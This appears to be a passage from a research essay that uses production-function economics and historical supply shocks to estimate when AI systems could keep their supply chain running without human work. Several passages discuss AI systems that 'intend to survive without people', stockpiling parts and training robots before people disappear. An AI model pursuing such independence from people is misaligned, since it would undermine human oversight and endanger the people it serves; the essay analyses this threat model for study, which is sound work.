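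Each calibration has three simulated futures. In the first, machines eventually do every task. In the second, 3 percent of tasks always require people. In the third, the share left to people approaches zero but never reaches it. Under the historical calibration, the first two futures are indistinguishable for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first and falls toward half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve, in the second.

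A rough calculation suggests why it takes so long. If the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking by 1.7 percent a year, it falls from 19 percent to about 5 percent in 75 years, still short of the last 3 percent, where the futures differ. The simulated rate of automation does rise, but slowly.

This result matters more for AI's independence than the growth forecasts do. In the first future, machines can do even the hardest task from the start, but so badly that firms still hire people for it. Y₀, the output without people, is therefore always above zero, though it may be tiny at first. In the second future, Y₀ is always zero. Seventy-five years of GDP and wage data could fit both futures, so steady economic growth would be poor evidence about whether machines were approaching self-sufficiency. Observations of what machines can do in the remaining tasks would be much better evidence.

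### Models without bottlenecks

Other economists get much faster growth by assuming that tasks are easier to substitute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when software research is fully automated and research in other sectors is 5 percent automated.

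Davidson and colleagues use the Cobb-Douglas function in their main model, and they state in the January 2026 version that they set bottlenecks aside. One mathematical advantage of this choice is that with σ = 1, automating a given share of tasks has the same proportional effect however far machines have already improved. The strengths of the different feedback loops can then be combined into a single condition for explosive growth, which is that the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find.

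The assumed elasticity has a large effect on how much partial automation can raise output. Suppose machines do tasks that make up 5 percent of costs and become a thousand times more productive at them. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), output rises 41 percent. If the machines become a million times more productive, output doubles, and it can keep rising without limit as their productivity grows. At lower elasticities the gain is capped, however productive the machines become, at 5.3 percent for σ = 0.5 and 2.2 percent for σ = 0.3.

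Most estimates of σ are well below 1, so ignoring bottlenecks needs some other justification. Davidson and colleagues give one in their later version, where they find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if machines take over tasks fast enough.

In Jones and Tonetti's equations, when machines are plentiful and σ is below 1, output per person grows at about the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks, divided by 1−σ, plus any improvement in people's own productivity. At σ = 0.3, automating 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year supports growth of about 3 percent a year, and automating 20 percent supports nearly 29 percent. Each bottleneck still limits output while it lasts, but that time is short when automation is fast.

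Cobb-Douglas is an optimistic assumption about growth, but under it output still falls to zero if all human work stops. The six-year simulation therefore gives no reason to think that AI systems could do without people before the last tasks were automated.

### The fixed list of tasks

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth. Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links exist but doubts that humans will be the weak links for much longer. In Bayesian Investor's view, AI systems became general-purpose learners about a decade ago, too late to affect data that end between 2017 and 2023. Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will do general labor as well as a typical person by about 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 percent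 a year by 2040. After 2030, growth would be limited mostly by factors such as energy.

At σ = 0.2 or 0.3, growth of 30 percent would require machines to take over between a fifth and a quarter of the remaining human tasks every year, which would halve the number left about every three years. At the rate Jones and Tonetti measured, halving it takes about forty years. The faster rate is harder to reach for physical tasks than for tasks done on a computer, because somebody has to build the robots, but the historical data don't rule it out for a technology that can learn many tasks at once.

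Bayesian Investor seems wrong to attribute the model's slow growth almost entirely to the low elasticity. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, raising the initial rate of automation from 1.7 to 4 percent a year increases Φ from about 1 to about 2 with no change in σ. Getting the same effect from σ alone would require raising it from 0.3 to about 0.7. The post argues more convincingly that the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering once machines can do all of the tasks.

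The fixed list of tasks is also a limitation, though it is hard to say which way it biases the results. Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to include only tasks that firms performed both in 1950 and today. The list therefore leaves out work that automation created, such as repairing computers, which may make people look less necessary than they are. It also leaves out work that disappeared because firms changed their methods, so it may understate how easily an economy can get rid of a human task. Jones and Tonetti treat a new method as a better way of doing an old task, because adding new essential tasks to their model could reduce output.

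They suggest that people may keep some kinds of work for decades, such as caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sports. Only the rewiring is clearly something an AI supply chain would need. So even if their forecast for the whole economy is right, machines could take over the last human tasks in the AI supply chain much earlier.

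### From modest changes to no human work

All of these estimates come from economies with plenty of workers. Jones and Tonetti's growth rates imply that capital per hour of work in US private business rose about tenfold between 1950 and 2023, but the rise was spread over 73 years, and technology was changing throughout. Studies that compare places cover a much narrower range, because wages in one American city are rarely more than a few times those in another.

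Reducing human work to 1 percent of its present level, with the same machines, would raise the ratio of machine to human work a hundredfold. For firms to choose that ratio, wages would have to rise 10,000-fold relative to capital costs if σ were 0.5, and more than 700-fold if it were 0.7. No data set contains prices like these, so using either value to predict the outcome means assuming that σ stays constant far outside the range in which anyone has measured it.

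For AI, there is reason to expect the elasticity of substitution with labor to vary, because using AI for a task involves a fixed cost, such as training a model, as well as a cost for each use. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these costs and derives an elasticity between labor and AI from them. AI's advantage over people then depends on the scale at which firms use it.

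Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a model to inspect parts costs $1 million, each inspection then costs 10 cents, and a person charges $1 per inspection. A firm with 100,000 parts would not switch to the model unless the person's price rose about tenfold. At a firm with a million parts, an 11 percent rise would be enough to replace every inspector. Researchers studying the small firm would find no substitution at ordinary wages, while those studying the large firm might estimate a very high elasticity.

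Even a perfect measurement at today's mix of inputs would leave the main question open. The table compares three invented factories in which people account for 33 percent of costs. The first has a constant σ of 0.5. The second is similar but adds clumsy robots that can do a twentieth of the work people do today. The third can't produce anything without a minimum crew equal to 2 percent of its present workforce. Near today's mix, all three have elasticities between 0.49 and 0.52. Output is scaled so that today's level is 1.

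| Human work left | Constant σ | Clumsy robots | Minimum crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

The factory with clumsy robots would keep 13 percent of its output if it had no workers, while the other two would produce nothing. A researcher could not use standard estimates of σ to tell the three factories apart. Doing so would require testing the robots directly or finding cases in which an input nearly disappeared.

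## What happened when firms and countries suddenly lost an input

If everyone died, AI systems would lose all human work at once. No economy has experienced a loss like that, but firms and countries have suddenly lost parts, fuel, workplaces and individual employees, and economists have measured the effects. Two of the best-studied losses were of materials, so their elasticities measure how easily other inputs replace a missing material, rather than missing human work. They still show how much output falls in the first weeks and months, before anyone has had time to rebuild a factory.

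### Missing parts after the 2011 earthquake

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off northeastern Japan caused a tsunami that flooded towns and disabled the Fukushima nuclear plant. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percent within a month. Parts already at sea kept arriving in the United States for a few weeks, and then US imports from Japan fell by about a fifth.

Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, studied how the earthquake affected American factories owned by Japanese companies. These factories still had their workers and machines, and lacked only some parts. Japanese inputs made up 22 percent of their costs on average, compared with 1 percent at other firms.

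The team linked US Census Bureau trade records to data on who owned each firm, then compared the Japanese-owned firms with other multinationals of similar size in similar industries. Most of the firms had no monthly output figures, so the team used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in. By May, this measure was 53 percent below its earlier trend. Better data exist for cars. Production at Japanese-owned car plants in North America was 59 percent below trend in the same month and didn't recover until September. Across the Japanese-owned firms, output fell about one for one with imports of parts.

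This loss was large enough to distinguish between values of σ, unlike the loss of a tenth of the technicians in the chip factory. By the withdrawal formula, halving an input that accounts for 22 percent of costs reduces output by 14 percent at σ = 1, 18 percent at σ = 0.5, 31 percent at σ = 0.2 and 50 percent at σ = 0. Boehm and colleagues found falls in output that fit only values of σ close to 0.

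The firms did not cut their workforces significantly, so they had people and machines to spare, and these could not make up for the missing parts. A one-for-one drop alone would not prove this. If a factory sent workers home in proportion to the missing parts, it would be doing the same thing on a smaller scale, so it would shrink in step with its imports whatever σ was.

Boehm and colleagues also estimated the elasticities directly, finding 0.03 between materials and the combination of labor and capital, and 0.2 between Japanese materials and other materials. At firms without Japanese owners, the second figure was between 0.4 and 0.6. It is probably lower at Japanese-owned factories because they import mostly from their parent companies, which presumably supply specialized parts that are hard to get elsewhere. In the published version, Boehm and colleagues (2019) call the relationship between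 imported and domestic inputs "close to Leontief".

The estimate of 0.03 has a wide confidence interval, from 0.03 to 0.67, as Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) note in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, their study of the same earthquake's effects inside Japan. Their own results suggest much easier substitution. They used a credit agency's records of which firms buy from which, covering about half of all firms in Japan, and identified 20,861 firms in the disaster area. To avoid counting direct damage, they excluded the remaining firms in the four worst-hit prefectures.

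Over the following year, firms with a supplier in the disaster area grew 3.8 percentage points more slowly than firms five or more supply-chain links away, and firms with a customer there grew 3.1 points more slowly. The damage was still visible four links from the disaster area. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the earthquake reduced Japan's economic growth that year by 0.47 percentage points, and that the figure would have been 0.21 if firms in the disaster area had not traded with the rest of the country.

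These figures imply an elasticity of about 0.6 between a firm's purchased inputs and its own labor and capital, and about 1.2 between one purchased input and another. Both are approximate because the team did not know how much equipment each firm had lost and assumed 32.5 percent for all of them. With lower and higher assumed losses based on government figures, the first elasticity ranges from 0.40 to 0.69 and the second from 1.14 to 1.27.

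The σ estimate of 1.2 treats every purchased input as equally easy to replace, so it is an average over screws, cardboard boxes and custom-made engine controllers. Some of these inputs could be essential, even though a σ of 1.2, taken literally, means that none are. The estimate also uses annual data, which can miss a short stoppage. A factory that lost half its output for three months would lose an eighth of its yearly sales, and less if it caught up afterward. The same stoppage would matter a great deal to a supply chain with nobody to restart it.

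The technicians in a chip factory are probably more like the specialized parts than the average input, because much of what they know applies to particular machines. So the elasticity estimates near zero are the better guide to the first few months without the technicians.

### The German gas debate

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was getting more than half of its natural gas from Russia, and Germans argued about whether they could afford to stop buying it. Within two weeks, Bachmann, Baqaee and seven other economists predicted in *What if?* that ending all Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent in the short run, compared with a 4.5 percent fall in 2020.

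Industry expected far worse. The chief executive of BASF, the world's largest chemical producer, asked whether Germans wanted to "destroy our entire economy". Trade unions and business associations paid for studies that put the loss at 6 to 12 percent. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work.

Much of the disagreement was about σ, which here measures how easily other inputs can replace gas. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) illustrates this with a CES function in which gas accounts for 1 percent of costs. If Germany loses 20 percent of its gas, output falls by 20 percent under Leontief (σ = 0), because a fifth of the country's workers and machines would be idle. Raising σ to just 0.05 reduces the fall to 2.7 percent, and under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) it is 0.2 percent.

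Russia cut gas deliveries in June 2022 and stopped direct pipeline flows to Germany at the end of August, which made it possible to check the original forecast. Moll and Schularick, who evaluated it, had also helped write it, but the official figures support them. German GDP grew by almost 2 percent in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. From July 2022 to March 2023, industry used 26 percent less gas than in earlier years, but total industrial production declined only slightly.

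Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper fell by close to 20 percent. Moll and colleagues found no sign that the losses spread down the supply chain, partly because customers bought from abroad. Many people had feared that less glass, for example, would lead to fewer bottles and then less medicine. BASF made much less ammonia at its main German site and imported it from its plants in other countries.

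They think the industry leaders may have been right about their own equipment. A glass furnace built for gas can't switch to oil overnight. But, as with the accounting and bricklaying firms, an economy can use less gas without changing any furnaces if those that need the most gas produce less and others produce more. This is less reassuring for the AI supply chain, where only a few companies work at each stage of chip production and there may be no other plant to take over.

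The crisis also allows a rough estimate of σ from the share of spending that went to gas. In Germany, that share rose from about 1 percent to about 4 percent at its peak, while gas use fell by 20 percent. In a CES function, this implies a σ of about 0.14, which is lower than most estimates for capital and labor. The true value could be quite different, because the share is a brief monthly peak and the fall in use is an average over nine months. Although gas was hard to replace, the economy got through the crisis because gas was a small part of costs and most of it was still available.

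The table applies the same function to larger losses. The 41 percent row shows what Germany would have faced if nobody had replaced the Russian gas. Moll and colleagues also give three of the figures for a 20 percent loss, and the rest of the table is illustrative calculations.

| Gas lost | Output lost, σ = 0 (Leontief) | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.14 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
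| 41% | 41% | 25% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 79% | 2.3% |
| All of it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a σ of 0.14, Germany could lose 41 percent of its gas and hardly suffer, but losing 90 percent would be almost as bad as the BASF executive feared. He mistakenly expected a loss like the one in the top row to do the damage shown in the bottom rows. Citing Germany's recovery as evidence that AI systems could do without people would be the opposite mistake, because it would use the effects of a partial loss to predict those of a much larger one.

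### Imports, weather and subsidies

Critics of the optimistic reading say that Germany was lucky, or that it never really lost its gas. The second objection is stronger, because extra imports from other countries, especially Norway, replaced about four-fifths of the lost Russian gas, which had amounted to 41 percent of Germany's earlier consumption. About half of the 20 percent cut in use went into storing more gas than usual, so Germany could have cut less if it had been willing to enter the next winter with smaller reserves.

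Only part of the extra gas came from new supply. Demand across the European Union fell by 18 percent, which left more for Germany. Europe as a whole therefore had to substitute too, and it did so without a deep recession.

The weather mattered much less. Moll and colleagues compared 2022 with the long-run warming trend and found that mild temperatures explained 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours of gas that Germans saved, or about 13 percent. Germany was also unlucky that French nuclear plants produced less than usual and a drought reduced hydroelectric power, so German power stations could save very little gas.

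Government subsidies protected incomes but did little to keep gas use up. They were based on past gas use, so households and firms still paid the full market price for each additional unit and kept all the savings from using less. The crisis did hurt people in ways that GDP doesn't capture, since German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since 1950. The fall in wages is a serious objection to calling the outcome painless, but it doesn't show that production depended on Russian gas.

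Skeptics also argue that Germany coped only because it kept importing Russian gas from April to August and could fill its storage. Moll and colleagues reply that storage was still 65 percent full at the end of the winter, and would have been 25 percent full without those imports. The 25 percent figure assumes that an earlier cutoff would not have led anyone to use more gas or find less elsewhere. Even so, German firms had several months' warning, unlike the American factories in 2011.

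The economist James Hamilton made a different criticism in his published comment on the paper. The simple calculation rules out a recession by assumption, because it holds the use of labor and machines constant, and in a recession many of them are idle. Past oil shocks did much of their harm by leaving workers and machines idle, as drivers paid more for fuel and bought fewer cars. Hamilton agreed that this effect turned out to be small in Germany.

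### Which inputs stopped production in the lockdowns

The lockdowns of 2020 resemble a loss of human work more closely, because governments closed workplaces and sent people home within days. In *In and out of lockdown*, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021) modeled how the effects spread between British industries. They argue that standard production functions, at least in their simplest forms, cannot describe substitution in such a shock.

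A single value of σ can't correctly describe both essential and inessential inputs. A power company, for example, buys gas, turbine parts and restaurant meals. In a Leontief function, all three are necessary, so closing the restaurants would eventually shut down the power plant. A CES function with a higher σ avoids that result, but then restaurant meals can partly make up for missing gas.

The model therefore uses ratings from analysts at the research firm IHS Markit, who judged which inputs each industry needs to keep producing. An industry stops producing if a critical input runs out, but can carry on without non-critical ones. A middle category covers inputs that are important but perhaps not critical. *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020) tested an earlier version of the model with these inputs treated both as critical and as non-critical. It also tested the Leontief function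 and a function in which shortages of one input don't matter as long as there are enough inputs in total. Of the five functions compared, Leontief produced the largest falls in output, consumption, profits and pay.

Under this approach, rating every human task in the AI supply chain as critical or non-critical would be more useful than a better estimate of σ. Such a rating would be close to the supply-chain map Cotra wants someone to make. It would probably differ from a ranking by cost or size. Pichler and colleagues found that output multipliers, a popular measure of how strongly the rest of the economy is tied to an industry, were only mildly useful for predicting the damage from a shock.

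Their model also tracks stocks, which can make an input look unnecessary for a while. Suppose a chip factory has a 30-day supply of a critical chemical when deliveries fall by half. It could run normally for 60 days, and then its output would fall by half. An economist using data from the first month would conclude that the factory didn't need the missing deliveries, but using data from the third month would find that it needs the chemical in fixed proportion to its output. Machines in good repair are a stock of past human work, so if everyone died, people might look unnecessary for the first few weeks.

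### When a single worker dies

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger and Heining, 2022) studied the smallest withdrawal of human work, the loss of one person. It used German administrative records to examine 34,000 unexpected deaths of employees. A worker may resign because the firm is in trouble, but that is unlikely to explain a sudden death, so what happens after a death is better evidence of what the worker contributed.

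When a worker died, the remaining workers' wages rose on average, and they became more likely to stay at the firm. The death would not have changed their pay if the firm could have hired an equally good outsider the next day at the usual wage. The firms evidently preferred their existing workers to anyone they could hire from outside.

The average combines two opposite effects. Colleagues in the same occupation earned more, as one would expect if they took over some of the work. But when a highly skilled or specialized worker died, colleagues in other occupations earned less. Jäger and Heining conclude that replacing a worker is costly, especially in thin labor markets, where few people have the right skills.

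The pay cuts show that other workers were more productive with the specialist around, but they don't prove that specialized workers are essential. In a CES function, losing 1 percent of the specialists' work reduces the value of everyone else's work by s/σ percent, where s is the specialists' share of costs. If that share is 5 percent, the value falls by 0.1 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 0.025 percent at σ = 2, although the specialists are essential only in the first case. Only the size of the cuts, therefore, could show whether the firm could manage without such people.

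The study also measures how hard it is to replace one person with another. Firms that lost a specialist could still advertise the job, promote someone or call a former employee. The finding about thin markets is the most relevant to the AI supply chain. If replacing a specialist is costly when a few dozen people in the region have the right skills, it is likely to be much harder when the only possible replacements are robots that nobody has trained for the job.

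### What carries over to a world without people

In all of these cases, people found the substitutes. The economist Tarek Hassan read what executives of German companies told investors about gas in the second half of 2022. Of the 157 sentences he found about how they planned to cope, about 30 percent concerned switching to other fuels, 25 percent using less gas, 23 percent finding other suppliers and 8 percent government help. The metals company Aurubis, for instance, said it could make steam with fuel oil or electricity. Somebody had to think of that, check that it was safe and be able to run the boilers differently.

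AI systems might plan the changes as well as people or better, but the changes also require physical work on the equipment. Unless robots can already do that work, the historical cases overstate how well AI systems would cope with suddenly losing human labor. Cotra argues that AI systems would learn missing skills faster than people would. That could offset some of the bias, but only while the machines they need for learning keep running.

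The losses were also partial. When gas became scarce, German firms gave up the uses that were worth least to them, such as making ammonia that they could buy elsewhere. They never had to manage without the last tenth of their gas. Looking only at partial losses therefore also makes people seem less necessary than they are, and the table of gas losses shows how large this bias can be.

Trade also continued. Japan's largest ports reopened within days of the earthquake, and the missing parts started arriving again because people in Japan repaired their factories. Germany could let its chemical production fall by a fifth because other countries still made chemicals. If everyone in the world died, there would be no unaffected region to buy from. Germany's experience would be a better guide to what would happen if workers in one country refused to cooperate with AI systems while workers elsewhere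 kept cooperating.

In other ways, the American factories of 2011 are too pessimistic a comparison for AI systems that intend to survive without people. The earthquake gave nobody time to prepare, whereas these systems could stockpile spare parts, train robots on the remaining tasks and wait until they were ready. The comparison is fairer if people die for reasons that the AI systems neither planned nor expected.

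Part of the damage in the lockdowns and in past oil shocks also came from customers who stopped spending. An AI supply chain that makes things only for its own use has no customers to lose, so its output would fall less than those episodes suggest. And most firms in 2011 expected their parts to return within months, so it made sense to wait rather than redesign the product. If the loss had been permanent, they would have had more reason to look for a substitute and more time to find one.

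No working site in these cases lost all its people. A company could test this by locking the staff out of an automated chip line or data center for a month, allowing no outside repairs or advice, and recording what stopped first and whether the machines could restart it. The test would not show what happens when suppliers also lose their people, but it would measure output with no human work on site, which no estimate of σ has done.

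## Why substitution gets easier with time

If a chip factory locked out its staff for a month, it would have to rely on its existing machines. Over ten years, its owners could replace those machines with ones designed to run without technicians. Economists therefore distinguish a short-run elasticity, which applies while firms keep their present equipment and methods, from a long-run elasticity, which applies once they have had time to change both.

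### Old machines and new ones

A company buying an etching machine can often pay more for a model that needs less attention. Once the machine is installed, it needs a fixed number of technician-hours, whatever technicians cost. Economists call such equipment putty-clay because its design can be changed, like soft putty, until it is built, and is then fixed, like fired clay. Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, explains that a large stock of putty-clay machines keeps σ low at first, but that σ can be much higher once firms have replaced them.

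Suppose machines last ten years, so a tenth of them wear out each year, and technicians' wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. Suppose also that σ is 1 when firms choose new machines, so from the start they can buy machines that need about 9 percent less technician time than the ones they replace. An economist who measured σ after one year would get about 0.1, because nine-tenths of the machines would still be old. The estimate would rise to about 0.5 after five years and 1 after ten.

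### Many plants with fixed proportions

Some substitution can happen without new equipment if plants use different mixes of machines and labor. Suppose plant A needs 1 machine-hour and 4 technician-hours to make a batch of chips, while plant B needs 4 machine-hours and 1 technician-hour. At full capacity each makes 100 batches, and together they use 500 hours of each input. If half of the technicians leave, the company can produce the most by keeping plant B at full capacity and sending the remaining technicians to plant A. Output then falls by 31 percent instead of 50 percent, although neither plant has changed its own mix of machines and labor.

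Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy made up of only such plants can behave exactly like a Cobb-Douglas function. *Activity Analysis* (ten Raa, 2021) sets out the conditions. Each plant has fixed requirements per unit of output and a limited capacity. Capacity follows a Pareto distribution, so the capacity of plants needing less than a given amount of an input rises as a power of that amount. If the power is κ for machine time and λ for labor, the Cobb-Douglas exponents are κ/(κ+λ+1) and λ/(κ+λ+1).

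With κ = 1 and λ = 2, for example, the exponents are 0.25 and 0.5, so halving human work reduces output by 29 percent. The exponents add up to less than 1 because the good plants have limited capacity, so expanding output means using worse ones.

The condition is hard to meet when human work becomes very scarce. With λ = 2, for any amount of labor x, however small, plants that need less than x/10 must have a hundredth as much capacity as plants that need less than x. The two-plant company doesn't meet the condition, because its output per technician-hour can never exceed plant B's. Even an economy that meets it has no plants that run without labor. If a few did, some output would continue after a complete withdrawal of human work, but the economy's σ at ordinary wages might look much the same.

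### The search for new methods

Houthakker's model describes plants that already exist, while Jones (2005) applied a similar idea to techniques that nobody has discovered yet. In Jones's model, each technique combines work and capital in fixed proportions, and research finds techniques at random. Techniques differ in their output per hour of work, a, and their output per unit of capital, b. Jones assumes that a and b come from independent Pareto distributions, so very productive techniques are rare, and doubling the target for either one always reduces the chance of reaching it by the same factor.

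In one of his simulations, the chance that a technique beats both a and b is proportional to a^(−4)·b^(−2). If researchers have found N techniques, the best ones lie roughly where N·a^(−4)·b^(−2) = 1. A technique that fully uses the available capital K and labor L has a = Y/L and b = Y/K. Substituting these gives

Y = N^(1/6)·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3)

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, although every technique in it is Leontief. Jones drew 300 techniques in a simulation and got a capital exponent of 0.336, very close to the predicted third.

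The table uses this formula to show what happens when human work shrinks and capital stays the same. The numbers are illustrative.

| Human work left | Output with the old technique | Output with the best known technique | Techniques needed to restore output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 16 times as many |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 10,000 times as many |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 100 million times as many |
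| None | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

Switching techniques helps at every level of human work except zero. No technique in a Pareto distribution has infinite output per hour of human work, so in this model people remain essential in the long run too.

The long-run elasticity of 1 also depends on the assumed distribution of technique quality. *A new class of production functions* reports that changing Jones's assumptions "even very slightly" overturns the Cobb-Douglas result. With a Weibull distribution, which makes extremely good techniques much rarer, the long-run function is a CES function instead.

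Jones inferred the long-run value of σ rather than measuring it. He noted that most estimates of σ were below 1 and that capital's share of income often moved a great deal. In US agriculture it rose from 25 percent in 1960 to 42 percent in 1996, while in car making it fell from 41 to 22 percent. Neither observation fits a Cobb-Douglas function, where σ is 1. But American growth had been steady for 125 years while equipment got cheaper, and standard growth theory seemed to require a Cobb-Douglas function to explain that combination. A σ that starts low and rises to 1 would fit all of this evidence. That inference is reasonable, but it is not the only possible one. In their later model, Jones and Tonetti keep σ between tasks at 0.3, and the automation of further tasks offsets the effect on income shares.

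### How American firms adjusted to expensive energy

The best evidence on how short-run and long-run substitution differ concerns energy. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) found a very low short-run σ between energy and the combination of capital and labor in the United States, but significant substitution in the long run, as firms developed energy-saving technology. An earlier draft, *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), describes the method in full.

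The draft uses annual data on coal, oil and gas from 1949 to 2009. When fuel prices rose, fuel's share of national income rose almost in step, because firms kept using nearly as much fuel. The team could not estimate σ from the data alone, so they also assumed that technology changes smoothly.

If σ were 0.8, firms should have cut their fuel use sharply when prices jumped in 1973. They did not, so a σ of 0.8 fits the data only if energy-saving technology collapsed that year and then improved by more than 50,000 percent between 1980 and 1998. A σ of 0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, best avoids such implausible swings. This is well below the 0.14 implied by German gas use in 2022, perhaps partly because adding the three fuels together hides any switching between them.

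Energy efficiency then improved faster in response to the higher price. It had improved by only 0.15 percent a year before 1973, but from 1973 to 1981 it improved by 3.69 percent a year, which cut the fuel needed for a given output by about a quarter. When fuel became cheaper again, the improvement slowed to 1.8 percent a year. Energy's share of income rose and fell over these six decades with no obvious long-run trend, which is roughly what we would expect if the long-run σ were 1.

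But the adjustment was slow. At the average pace after 1973, 2.44 percent a year, halving the fuel needed for a given output takes about 29 years. It also seems to have held back other technology, which improved more slowly when energy-saving technology improved faster. The team interprets this as a limit on researchers' time, since those who work on saving fuel can't work on something else at the same time.

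The size of the long-run response is much less certain than its direction. The 2012 draft predicted that energy's share of income would eventually approach one half if oil were the only source, or just under 30 percent with an alternative. In a 2019 working paper, Hassler and colleagues put the share a little below 10 percent. These estimates come from models fitted to one large price shock and its aftermath, and they aren't enough to determine whether the long-run σ is 0.8, 1 or 1.2.

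Other research also suggests that substitution gets easier with time. In the 1970s, economists who followed American industry from year to year found that energy and capital were complements, while those who compared countries found that they were substitutes. The second group argued that differences between countries better reflect the long run, because each country has had decades to adapt to its own prices. Casey (2017) reproduces both the short-run and long-run patterns with a putty-clay model of American energy use. The two studies of the 2011 earthquake estimated σ for parts and materials at 0.2 over the first months and about 1.2 over a year, but they covered different firms, so time may explain only part of the gap.

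None of this fuel-saving technology made fuel unnecessary. In *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), oil becomes unnecessary only when Hassler and colleagues add renewable energy, which they assume can replace it with a σ above 1. Oil's share of energy then falls toward zero while output keeps growing. Better tools for technicians are like more efficient engines, in that they save human work without replacing it, while robots that can do the repairs are like solar panels.

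### Whether substitutes arrive before the equipment fails

A high long-run elasticity helps an AI supply chain only if enough of the chain survives until substitution becomes easier. Suppose 99 percent of the workers die and cost shares match the chip factory's. If σ is 0.3 at first, output falls to 4 percent of its old level, short of the 15 percent needed for upkeep in the earlier example. If σ eventually rises to 1, the surviving workers and the same machines could produce 79 percent of the old output.

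The supply chain might become able to run without people if its equipment wears out at the normal rate. If 5 percent of the equipment wears out each year and all the remaining output goes into replacing it, about 70 percent of the equipment is left after ten years. But the normal rate assumes normal maintenance, and a pump that would last twenty years with regular servicing may seize up within months without it.

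The table shows how much equipment would be left by the time a substitute for the missing repair work was ready. It assumes that machines fail at random and that nothing can repair them until then.

| Time for half the equipment to fail | Left after 1 month | Left after 1 year | Left after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% | 6% | 0.002% |
| 1 year | 94% | 50% | 6% |
| 5 years | 99% | 87% | 57% |

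A substitute that takes a year to build would arrive in time for equipment in the bottom row, but perhaps not for that in the top row. The supply chain needs every kind of essential equipment, so the kind that fails first sets the deadline. Spare parts extend the deadline, as long as machines can install them.

AI's independence from people can be gradual when measured over ten years and abrupt when measured over one. Suppose that building robots to replace the last technicians would take four years today, and that progress in robotics halves this time every year. Suppose also that the supply chain can last one year without repairs. If everyone died today, the robots would be ready three years too late. If everyone died three years from now, the robots would take six months to build and be ready in time. The outcome changes from collapse to survival after two years, when the building time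 falls below one year.

If people are still alive, nothing remarkable has to happen at that point, and companies would still be replacing technicians a few at a time. AI systems with four years' notice could survive even with today's robots, because people would keep the equipment running while the systems prepared. The date at which AI systems stop needing people therefore depends on how much warning they get.

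### How fast AI systems could reorganize production

The historical gap between short-run and long-run substitution reflects the speed at which people work. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI systems might close it much faster. He imagines millions of AI researchers joining an AI company with no added computer chips. At first they would have too few chips to be of much use. Drawing on Jones, he expects them to find research methods that suit the new mix of inputs, and he thinks this could take "days or weeks" instead of years or decades.

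Davidson is writing about software research, where his argument is plausible because a new way of running experiments may need little more than new code on the same chips. That leaves open how much the new method would help when chips are scarce.

The argument is much weaker for mines and factories. Suppose a new production line takes six months to design and eighteen months to build. AI systems that think a hundred times faster could finish the design in two days, but that would only cut the total from 24 months to about 18. To save more time, they would also have to speed up construction.

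Robots might build factories faster than people do now. According to Binder, most factories take one to two years from groundbreaking to operation, but the best large projects take about six months, and robots could work around the clock. He calculated how construction delays would slow the growth of an American economy in which machines do all the work. If that economy reinvests half its output and runs its equipment day and night, energy production doubles in 2.6 years when new plants start working immediately, 4.3 years with a half-year delay, and 5.8 years with a one-year delay. Each half-year of delay adds 1.5 to 1.7 years because the factories that make machinery have to wait for machinery too.

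Binder assumes that machines can do every job from the start and that the economy keeps supplying people with everything they consume now, so these figures don't estimate how long AI systems would need to replace missing workers. A supply chain that lacked robots for a few tasks would have much less to build than a second set of power plants. But it would have to build those robots with equipment that was already failing, and even a few custom-made robots can take a long time to build if the factory that makes their motors has stopped.

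AI systems might also convert existing equipment to new uses. In Binder's model, this saves a few months at most. One reason is that people are using most of the equipment, which would no longer be true if everyone were dead. The other is that much of the remaining capital is housing, which is of little use for making robots whoever owns it.

So fast thinking could shorten the physical long run, perhaps from decades to a few years, but there is little reason to expect it to shrink to weeks. The exception is when existing robots lack only a skill they could learn, such as how to change a valve. If their hands are already good enough, the change is mostly software, and Davidson's timescale might apply. Much therefore depends on whether robots need better software or better hardware, which Cotra and Lee disagree about.

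### Substitution arranged in advance

AI systems would benefit from the long-run elasticity if they replaced people deliberately, while people were still there to fix what went wrong. If people disappeared in a war or pandemic that the systems had not expected, the short-run elasticity would apply, and only existing substitutes would be available.

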